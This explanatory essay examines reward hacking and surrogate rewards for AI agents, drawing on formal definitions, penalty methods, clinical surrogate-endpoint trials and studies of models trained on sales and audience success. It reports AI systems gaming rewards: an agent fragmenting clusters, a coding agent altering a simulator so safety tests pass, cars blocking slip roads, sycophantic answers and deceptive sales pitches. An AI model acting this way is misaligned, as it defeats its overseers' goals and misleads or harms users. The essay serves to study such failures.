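### When value rises and then falls

A reward can also fail without any random error. Suppose a tutor's reward is $x$, the hours a learner practises each day, and the benefit to the learner is $4x - x^2$.

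| Hours of practice (reward) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit (value) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 |

Reward and value rise together up to two hours of practice. After that, more practice tires the learner, and at four hours the benefit is back to zero. If the learners in a study practised for up to one hour, the correlation between practice and benefit would be 0.996. An agent that persuaded its learners to practise for four hours would earn a higher reward than any in that study, but its learners would gain nothing.

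A careful statistician might notice that the benefit of extra practice was already shrinking within the first hour, fit a curve and predict the peak. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure model insufficiency, meaning that the model omits a term that is small in the observed range but large outside it. But sometimes the relationship changes abruptly, and a curve fitted to the ordinary range can't predict the change. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

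*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that was improving a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. Its score measured how alike the items in each cluster were. The agent found it could raise the score by making more and smaller clusters, and it did so until the deep levels of the hierarchy consisted of single items and the result was unusable. The developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once. The developers concluded that the criteria conflicted with each other and that more tuning wouldn't help.

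*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same rise and fall in a wide range of simulated environments. Beyond some critical point, further optimisation of an imperfect reward often lowers true performance. But this doesn't always happen. In earlier experiments, Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

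### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Two formal definitions of reward hacking have different implications for a reward that researchers have validated only by correlation.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a strict one. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward and $J_V(\pi)$ its expected return under the true objective. The reward is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

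$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi')$$

In other words, some switch from one policy to another raises the reward and lowers the value.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so the reward is hackable. If it is rewarded equally for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable as long as the robot's only options are to clean each room or not. The kitchen still earns no reward, but no choice of rooms has both a higher reward and a lower value to the owner than another.

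That safety disappears once the robot can clean a room some of the time. Cleaning the attic on alternate days earns an average reward of 0.5 and has a value of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns no reward but has a value of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose any mixture of actions, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the reward or the objective is constant. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have different weights, there is always a change in policy that raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the highest reward doesn't avoid this problem.

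By this definition, almost any reward with a correlation below 1 is hackable. But Skalse and colleagues stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A reward qualifies as hackable even if training never finds a reversal, or if the resulting loss is tiny. They also prove that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable reward differs meaningfully from the true objective.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in a way that is closer to how people choose rewards. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

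In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The self-driving cars were trained to increase average speed, as a proxy for short commutes. Under normal driving, the two go together. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while the cars stuck on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

Under this definition, reward hacking starts from a correlation between the reward and the intended outcome, so the correlation doesn't protect against it. Average speed would pass an ordinary validation study as a reward.

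### Penalties for straying

Developers can limit the search by penalising policies that move too far from the base policy. In RLHF they usually subtract a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new policy's choice of actions differs from the old one's:

$$\text{maximise} \quad E_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Penalizing KL divergence from the original model can work well when reward errors are light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail when they are heavy-tailed. Suppose that one output in a million gets an erroneous reward of a million. If the model instead produced that output once in ten thousand tries, the average reward from this error would rise from 1 to 100, while the KL divergence would be less than 0.0005. The penalty would be small because the model would still behave normally almost all the time.

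Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open-source reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. This is reassuring about those models, but it may not hold for grounded rewards, because income, sales and website visits can take extreme values that a neural network's score for a paragraph usually doesn't. Capping the reward would prevent the failure caused by heavy tails, but it wouldn't help the overworked language learner, whose four hours of practice are well within any natural cap.

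Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty directly from the correlation. With improvements measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

$$\text{true improvement} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. Take a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy improvement of one standard deviation. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up half of the base policy's time, $\chi^2$ is 1 and the true improvement is at least 0.63. If it spends half its time in situations that took up only 1% of the base policy's time, $\chi^2$ is about 24 and the bound drops to −1.3, which no longer rules out harm.

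The bound also shows why penalising unusual actions may not be enough. A controller that gives slightly too little insulin at every step never takes an unusual action, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the usual KL penalty on actions with a $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions together. Higher true rewards are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

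| Simulated task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training was disastrous in all three tasks without a penalty, but even a flawed reward produced real improvement with the better penalty. Those improvements are for the best penalty strength in each task, which the researchers could identify only because they could compute the true reward. The penalty also limited improvement in the pandemic task, where the policy achieved only a small part of what was possible.

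### How much a fixed reward must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the search must be limited when agents are sufficiently capable. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and that a designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They attribute the danger to the agent's competence, because an incompetent agent couldn't do this.

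A designer could forbid that trick, but there are too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues put a lower limit on the information about the designer's wishes that a safe reward must contain:

$$\text{information} \geq \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, u)$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. $v$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $u$ is roughly the value that results from optimising an arbitrary reward. $D$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are $v$ and $u$.

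If, for example, $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.01$ and $p$ is one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one acceptable outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes as contingencies. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

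The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People's preferences have more structure than that. Someone who dislikes one blackout, for example, will dislike most others. So the result is better evidence that a fixed reward could be dangerous than that every practical fixed reward will be dangerous. It doesn't cover rewards that change with feedback, such as Silver and Sutton's bi-level reward. Marklund and colleagues list continual learning of preferences as a possible remedy.

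They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, optimising some reward to a limited degree beats the best policy chosen without information. In the practice example, this would mean stopping somewhere before four hours. The proof shows that such a stopping point exists but doesn't give the designer a way to find it.

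### Checking the outputs that training will favour

Developers can also correct the reward before training on it. Usually, experts judge a sample of the current model's outputs, and the developers adjust the reward where it disagrees with the experts. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a sample will probably miss outputs that are rare now but that training will make common because the reward overrates them.

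Their remedy is envelope sampling. They first work out which outputs a model would favour if trained on the uncorrected reward. They then draw a sample from those outputs, giving extra weight to the less likely ones, and have experts judge it. They use these judgements to correct the reward before training the final model. This sampling minimises an upper limit on the loss from training on the wrong reward, provided that the true and corrected rewards are both close to the original, which usually can't be checked.

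The researchers tested the method on a language model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A second model scored the notes for completeness, so it tended to overrate notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Each sampling method supplied only eight judged notes, which a third model used to rewrite the scoring rules. The researchers then trained the note-writer and averaged the results over three runs.

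| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After correction with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After correction with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models scored better on completeness, so a developer who watched only the reward would have approved either. Another language model assigned the quality scores because having physicians review thousands of notes was impractical.

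In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the reward favoured agreeing with the user. The model's error rate was 3.1% at first and rose to 37.7% when it was optimised on the uncorrected reward. Correcting the reward with 256 ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, whereas correcting it with 256 envelope samples lowered the rate to 2.1%. The ordinary samples were nearly all correct answers, so they rarely exposed the flaw in the reward.

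The same approach would be harder to use with a grounded reward. An expert can judge a clinical note in minutes, but the value of a tutor's lessons may take two years to appear. Students would also have to learn from the version of the tutor most likely to have exploited the exam. The company could limit the risk by giving that version to a small group of volunteers and following them for two years. This would be a clinical trial of the policy that raises the surrogate most, with the true endpoint as its main outcome.

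## Health metrics as rewards

The health assistant that Silver and Sutton propose would earn its reward from resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. Doctors have run large trials that lowered patients' heart rates and counted heart attacks and deaths. They have done the same with blood sugar, which would be an obvious signal to add because some people with diabetes already wear a blood sugar sensor. The treatments moved the signals as intended, but in two of the three trials described below, there were more deaths among the patients whose signal had improved.

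### Two drugs that slow the heart

A fast resting heart rate predicts heart disease, both in the general population and among people who already have it. *Ivabradine in Stable Coronary Artery Disease without Clinical Heart Failure* (Fox, Ford and colleagues, 2014) tested whether slowing the heart reduces the risk. The trial, SIGNIFY, enrolled 19,102 people with stable coronary artery disease, no heart failure and a heart rate of at least 70 beats a minute. Ivabradine suits this question because it slows the heart by acting on its natural pacemaker, without changing blood pressure or how strongly the heart pumps. Doctors could adjust the dose at every visit to reach a target of 55 to 60 beats a minute.

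After a median of 28 months, 6.8% of the patients on ivabradine had died of cardiovascular causes or had a nonfatal heart attack, compared with 6.4% on placebo. Fox and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an 18% reduction. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.96 to 1.20, so a reduction of more than about 4% is unlikely. The researchers concluded that a fast heart rate is a marker of risk in these patients, and that lowering it doesn't change the outcome. They also considered whether the target heart rate was too low, since risk may rise again below some heart rate. An agent rewarded for every beat it removed would have no reason to stop at that point.

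Among patients whose angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) limited their daily activities, 7.6% of those on ivabradine died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, compared with 6.5% on placebo. Yet angina improved more often on ivabradine (24% against 19% after three months). Fox and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, because the trial as a whole found no significant difference. If the harm is real, a health assistant that checked its heart-rate reward against users' reports of chest pain would have found that the two agreed, even though the risk of a heart attack had risen.

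*Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2008) tested metoprolol, a beta-blocker. The body responds to surgery by releasing stress hormones that speed up the heart and increase its need for oxygen, and beta-blockers dampen this response. Smaller trials had suggested that beta-blockers prevent heart attacks after surgery, but between them those trials had recorded only 69 deaths, divided almost equally between the treated and control groups. POISE gave metoprolol or a placebo to 8,351 patients, from a few hours before surgery until 30 days afterwards.

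| | SIGNIFY: ivabradine | SIGNIFY: placebo | POISE: metoprolol | POISE: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 60.7 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Heart attack | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Death from any cause | 5.1% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Abnormally slow heartbeat | 18.0% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.4% |

Metoprolol prevented heart attacks, but it doubled the rate of strokes, from 0.5% to 1.0%, and raised deaths by a third. For every 1,000 patients treated, there were 15 fewer heart attacks, 8 more deaths and 5 more strokes. Low blood pressure is the most likely reason for the added harm. It was significant in 15.0% of patients on metoprolol and 9.7% on placebo, and patients who had it were far more likely to die.

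The main endpoint in POISE was the share of patients who died of cardiovascular causes, had a nonfatal heart attack or survived a cardiac arrest. This is much closer than heart rate to what patients care about, and it fell from 6.9% to 5.8%. But the endpoint left out strokes and deaths from other causes. It also counted a nonfatal heart attack the same as a death, so the fall in heart attacks outweighed a small rise in cardiovascular deaths. A reward built from serious medical events can still favour a harmful policy if it leaves some events out or weights them badly.

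Infection was the only cause of death that was significantly more common on metoprolol. Devereaux and colleagues suggest that the drug, by preventing a racing heart, may have delayed doctors in noticing infections. It may also have left patients less able to survive them. If the delay contributed to the deaths, lowering heart rate did harm partly by making it less useful as a warning. A health assistant that used drugs to keep its users' heart rates down could hide the same warning from them and their doctors.

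The extra deaths in POISE occurred even though staff checked each patient before every dose and withheld the drug if the heart rate was below 50 or the systolic blood pressure was below 100. Similar cut-offs might not be enough to protect users of a company's health agent.

### Why the route matters

Ivabradine does help patients with heart failure. Fox and colleagues suggest that the heart beats fast for different reasons in heart failure and in stable coronary disease. In heart failure, the body releases hormones that damage the heart further, in a vicious circle. Stable coronary disease doesn't involve this process unless the heart's main pumping chamber is also weak. The same drug can therefore lower heart rate in both groups of patients but benefit only one.

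Endurance training instead lowers resting heart rate by making the heart pump more blood with each beat, so it needs fewer beats at rest. The slower rate is a by-product of getting fitter, which also brings other benefits, such as stronger muscles. A wristwatch reading doesn't show whether training or a tablet lowered the rate.

Suppose an assistant can lower heart rate by several routes. Let $s_k$ be the average fall it achieves by route $k$, and let $\lambda_k$ be the health gained for each beat removed by that route, including any side effects. Then

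$$\Delta S = \sum_k s_k, \qquad \Delta T = \sum_k \lambda_k s_k$$

The reward depends only on the total fall in heart rate, but the user's health depends on how much of that fall comes from exercise rather than tablets. In the invented example below, the user gains 1 unit of health for each beat per minute cut by exercise and none for those cut by tablets.

| | Fall from exercise | Fall from tablets | Reward (total fall) | Health gained |
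|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 2 beats | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Updated assistant | 1 beat | 10 beats | 11 | 1 |

The update makes the reward more than five times as large and halves the benefit. The agent gets more reward from tablets because they lower heart rate in nearly everyone who takes them, while many users will ignore advice to exercise. If the company had validated the reward on versions that only gave exercise advice, it would have found a perfect relationship between heart rate and health, but that relationship would no longer hold once the assistant could influence prescriptions.

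### Blood sugar and deaths

HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin in a person's red blood cells that has sugar attached to it, and it reflects their average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Between 2003 and 2012, it was the main measure of success in all 26 diabetes trials that led to FDA approval, according to *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?* (Baechle, Scherler and colleagues, 2022). People with type 2 diabetes who have a higher HbA1c are more likely to die early.

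*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports on the ACCORD trial, which randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to a normal HbA1c target (below 6.0%) or a target of 7.0% to 7.9%. ACCORD is closer to training an agent than most drug trials are, because the treatment was a target rather than a particular drug. Doctors could choose and combine medicines for each patient and change them according to the response. The trial therefore tested what happens when skilled people pursue a surrogate by any approved means.

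Intensive treatment lowered the median HbA1c to 6.4% after a year, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years. Patients in the intensive group were also more likely to gain over 10 kilograms or to need help for low blood sugar. Slightly fewer of them had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes (352 against 371), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

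Some of the harm persisted after the treatment stopped. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that after a median of almost nine years the two groups no longer differed significantly in deaths from all causes, but the risk of cardiovascular death was still 20% higher in the group that had received intensive treatment.

*Epidemiologic relationships between A1C and all-cause mortality* (2010) found that, within the trial, a higher average HbA1c during treatment still went with a higher risk of death. The intensive strategy, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, appeared more dangerous than the standard one only among patients whose average stayed above 7%.

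This comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't establish whether trying to lower these patients' blood sugar harmed them or something else about them did. Severe low blood sugar, an obvious possible cause, doesn't seem to account for the extra deaths. The pattern is worrying for a health assistant whatever the cause. An agent rewarded for lowering blood sugar has the most reward left to gain from users whose levels haven't fallen, so it may keep pressing them hardest. Yet a company comparing its users would see that those with the best readings were healthiest, and might conclude that the reward was working.

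Other trials of intensive treatment didn't find the same increase in deaths. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two of them, ADVANCE and VADT.

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c reached, intensive against standard | 6.4% / 7.5% | 6.4% / 7.0% | 6.9% / 8.4% |
| Severe low blood sugar, intensive against standard | 16.2% / 5.1% | 2.7% / 1.0% | 21.1% / 9.9% |
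| Change in deaths with intensive treatment | +22% | −7% | +6.5% |

The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c, but deaths rose significantly in ACCORD and did not change significantly in ADVANCE. The ADVANCE patients started closer to the target and had far fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar. An agent's reward based only on the final reading would be the same for both groups, and one based on improvement would be higher for the ACCORD group.

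Baechle and colleagues point out that troglitazone left the market because of severe side effects, although it lowered blood sugar. Metformin seems to protect the heart more than its modest effect on HbA1c would suggest. To test the link across treatments, Baechle and colleagues compared effects on HbA1c with effects on deaths in 205 trials, which gave 346 pairs of effects. The correlation was −0.01 when they measured the effect on deaths as a relative risk and −0.09 as a difference in risk. They concluded that HbA1c is not a valid surrogate for death.

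The evidence is limited despite the number of trials. Half lasted 26 weeks or less, and all the trials together recorded 361 deaths, about one for each pair of effects. With so few deaths, chance would hide even a strong relationship. The result therefore shows only that these trials can't be used to predict effects on mortality from effects on HbA1c, and lowering HbA1c may still affect mortality.

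Studies disagree about whether lowering HbA1c reduces cardiovascular events, which are more common than deaths. Baechle and colleagues cite a review of large cardiovascular trials in which bigger reductions in HbA1c went with fewer events, with a correlation of 0.88. They doubt that blood sugar explains this, partly because patients in such trials could take other glucose-lowering drugs. *Glucose-Lowering and the Risk of Cardiovascular Events With Antidiabetic Therapies* covers 143 study arms with more than 20,000 events and reports no significant association between the reduction in HbA1c and the risk of an event. Until this is settled, an agent shouldn't be trained on HbA1c as a stand-in for longer life or better heart health.

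### Blood sugar and small blood vessels

The case for HbA1c is better when the outcome is damage to the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys. In four large trials, including ACCORD, patients with tighter control had about 20% fewer kidney events and 13% fewer eye events. Nerve damage was about equally common with and without tighter control.

The benefit of intensive glucose lowering depends on which kind of damage researchers count. Ismail-Beigi, Craven and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of intensive treatment of hyperglycemia on microvascular complications of type 2 diabetes in ACCORD*, looked first at advanced disease, meaning kidney failure or eye damage that needed laser treatment or surgery. By the time intensive treatment stopped, this had affected 443 patients in one group and 444 in the other. Earlier signs of damage improved. Intensively treated patients were about 30% less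 likely to develop macroalbuminuria, a large amount of protein in the urine that signals kidney damage. By some measures, fewer of them lost sight or feeling in their feet.

Ismail-Beigi and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they calculate that 15 independent tests would have a 54% chance of at least one false positive. The result for macroalbuminuria (high levels of protein in the urine) would survive such a correction, but macroalbuminuria is itself a surrogate for kidney failure. They also note that an earlier British trial, UKPDS, did find a reduction in advanced damage. Its patients were younger, began treatment soon after diagnosis and continued it for 11 years. HbA1c may therefore be a fair surrogate for small-vessel health if treatment starts early and continues long enough.

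For every 1,000 patients in ACCORD, intensive treatment prevented about 12 cases of macroalbuminuria and was followed by about 10 extra deaths. A health assistant might get a reward based on HbA1c whether a user asks it to "protect my eyes and kidneys" or to "help me live longer." Trials reasonably support using that reward for the first request but not the second, and pursuing it aggressively could be fatal for a patient like those in ACCORD.

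### Sleep and steps

Many measures have no such record of trials. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals Based on Surrogate* describes a search for meta-analyses of surrogate markers in more than three dozen chronic conditions other than cancer. For 59% of the markers, the researchers found no meta-analysis of randomised trials. A company that wants to reward an agent for sleep or steps would need the same kind of evidence, and would also have to consider how the agent could raise each measure.

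Sleep duration is a poor choice for a reward that rises with every extra hour. Another hour would probably help someone who sleeps for five, but someone who sleeps for ten may be doing so because they are ill or depressed. The agent could lengthen sleep by suggesting a regular bedtime or less coffee in the evening, or by suggesting a sedative, which can leave people drowsy the next day and make older people more likely to fall.

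Steps are closer to what the user wants, because walking is itself exercise. The greater danger is that the count leaves out other kinds of exercise. A user who gives up swimming for walking gains steps without necessarily getting fitter, and an agent rewarded for steps would encourage the switch. If people walk more only while they are receiving payments or prizes, a higher count after three months may also predict little about their health in ten years.

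Combining the signals, as Silver and Sutton suggest, gives limited protection. Suppose the reward adds one point for a 10-beat fall in heart rate, one for an extra hour of sleep and one for an extra 2,000 steps a day. A beta-blocker that slows the heart by 10 beats but leaves the user tired enough to walk 1,000 fewer steps would still earn half a point. Requiring that no signal gets worse would rule out the drug, but it would also rule out an early-morning swim that shortened the user's sleep by half an hour.

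Finding out whether such a reward improves health would take a very large trial. SIGNIFY needed about 17,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting an 18% reduction in events that affected 2.7% of patients a year. If only 0.3% of an app's users had such an event each year, a trial of the same length would need roughly 150,000 users. Detecting a 9% reduction would take more than four times as many. A popular app might have enough users, but the company would also need to learn which of them had died or had a heart attack. A shorter study of an AI coach that measured only steps or sleep would estimate $\Delta S$ but not $\Delta T$.

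### Which actions to allow

The value of a lower heart rate depends on how the agent achieves it, so the company has to choose the agent's permitted actions together with its reward. Sensible limits would allow one of Silver and Sutton's examples, in which the assistant considers recommending a local gym or a health podcast and predicts the effect on the user's heart rate or sleep. They would rule out another, in which the assistant uses reports of headache pain to improve the medication it recommends, because a stronger painkiller could score well on those reports for months while damaging the user's stomach.

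| Action | Effect on the signal | Should the agent be able to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a walk, a bicycle ride or a gym | Slows the heart by improving fitness | Yes, within limits on intensity |
| Suggest a regular bedtime or less evening coffee | Removes a common obstacle to sleep | Yes |
| Recommend a drug or change its dose | Can change the signal directly, with other effects on the body | No |
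| Discourage a drug that makes the signal worse | Improves the signal by withdrawing treatment | No |

The ban on discouraging drugs matters because some useful medicines worsen the metric being rewarded. For example, inhalers that relieve asthma can raise heart rate, so an agent rewarded for a low resting heart rate would get a higher reward if a user stopped using one.

A ban on recommending drugs is hard to enforce on an agent that talks to users, because it could keep telling a user that their heart rate is worrying until they asked a doctor for tablets. The company can remove the incentive by excluding changes caused by medicines from the reward. When a user starts or stops a drug that affects heart rate, the reward could restart from a new baseline once the drug has taken effect. This would require an accurate record of the user's medicines.

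Exercise advice needs limits too. The reward could stop increasing once heart rate reaches a healthy range for that user, so the agent gains nothing by pushing it lower. If a user's heart rate doesn't respond to a reasonable amount of exercise, the agent should suggest a medical check and stop asking for more exercise. With these limits, the company could test the reward in trials of exercise advice and apply the results to later versions that give similar advice. If the company then let the agent adjust prescriptions, those trials would no longer be evidence that a lower heart rate meant better health.

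## Sales and profit as rewards

Silver and Sutton list profit, sales and income as possible rewards. Money is a fast training signal. A shop can count a day's takings that evening, while a health company may wait ten years to find out whether its assistant has made users healthier. A bank balance is also exact to the cent and costs almost nothing to record. Totals are hard to fake because payments leave matching entries in the accounts of customers, banks and card companies.

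Prices are also evidence of value. A customer who understands a product and pays $10 for it probably values it at $10 or more, so an agent rewarded for sales has to find something people want. Sales alone are a poor reward because an agent could keep increasing them at a loss, for example by selling $10 notes for $9. Profit accounts for the business's expenses but leaves out any harm to others.

### What a bank balance leaves out

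For a shop owner, profit is close to the true endpoint, since this year's profit is probably a fairly good indicator of the business's long-term value. Profit is a worse surrogate for how the shop affects customers, suppliers and rivals.

This resembles the harm from a drug that acts outside the measured path, as torcetrapib seems to have done. The torcetrapib investigators found the harm because they were counting deaths among the patients who took the drug. But the people a business harms are often not in any study, and watching the company's account for longer reveals the harm only if those people stop buying, sue or complain to a regulator.

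Price-fixing is a simple example. Suppose several sellers buy water at $1.50 a bottle. When they compete, they charge $1.80 and sell 100 bottles. If they agree to charge $2.15 instead, they sell 80.

| Effect of the agreement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sellers' profit rises from $30 to $52 | +$22.00 |
| 80 customers pay 35 cents more | −$28.00 |
| 20 customers go without a bottle they valued at $1.80 to $2.15 | −$3.50 |
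| Everyone together | −$9.50 |

An agent that learned from profit would get a higher reward for the agreement, even though customers would pay for the entire gain and lose a further amount that benefits nobody.

Fines make profit reflect some of this harm. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, point out that the public usually bears such harm, and that companies may be held responsible only when a court finds them liable. If regulators catch one offence in 50, the fine has to be at least 50 times the gain before the offence stops being profitable on average. An agent trained on profit after fines can also raise its reward by becoming harder to catch.

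### Training on customers' choices

El and Zou tested the effects of training a model on its success with an audience, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for an electronic product from its Amazon description, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played each customer from a short biography. The sample biographies include one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other two tasks, the models wrote campaign statements for simulated voters and posts about news articles for simulated readers. El and Zou prompted the models to stay true to the source material.

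The study compared two kinds of training. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each customer thought of the pitches.

The researchers measured success by the excess win rate, which is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50 percentage points.

| Excess win rate | Sales | Elections | Social media |
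|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Each of these "sales" is therefore a simulated customer's choice between two pitches. The customers paid nothing and had to pick one of the two.

A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The figures are percentages of messages it flagged, averaged over three rounds of checking.

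| | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
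| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but the paper's summary makes the sales result look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. The 6.3% increase followed rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise followed training with text feedback and is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024.

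Even those three are doubtful. In the first of three rounds of checking, GPT-4o flagged 1.76% of the untrained model's pitches and 2.73% of the trained model's. In each of the other two rounds, it flagged 2.54% for both models. The summary's election figures also combine results from different models. The gain in votes is Llama's, while the increases in disinformation and populism are Qwen's.

The social media result for Qwen is much firmer, because disinformation nearly tripled after text feedback and the three rounds gave similar results. But Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular, so greater popularity doesn't always come with more disinformation. The disinformation check also flagged only numbers that weren't in the source, so it would catch a post that gave 80 deaths where the article had 78, but miss a false claim without numbers.

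El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers, voters and readers described only by traits such as age, sex, education and income. On average, misrepresentation and populist language again rose and election disinformation didn't change. Encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. This version provides the best evidence of deceptive selling. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training with text feedback, and the rate was higher in every round after training than in any round before it.

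It's less clear that deception caused the success. With the original audience, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about half while its sales hardly changed. Extra training on sales pitches may make a model exaggerate even if the exaggeration wins no customers. Training a control model on randomly chosen pitches would separate the effect of the extra training from that of customers' choices, but the study compared its trained models only with models without the extra training.

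The researchers checked their simulated customers against real people. Participants saw pairs of descriptions, one by untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% in simulation. The 925 answers came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so they aren't fully independent, and the published p-value of 0.00016 makes the result look more certain than it is. The result is still fair evidence that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to people.

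But the participants never received a product. One trained model invented the claim that a watch case was silicone. A real buyer would discover the actual material when the watch arrived, and could then return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication in this way. Unlike a reward based on the choice at checkout, one based on sales after returns would reflect some of that punishment.

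### A simulated year with a vending machine

Those models were small and wrote one message at a time. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, studies much stronger models over longer periods. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Some suppliers overcharge or try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the agent it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

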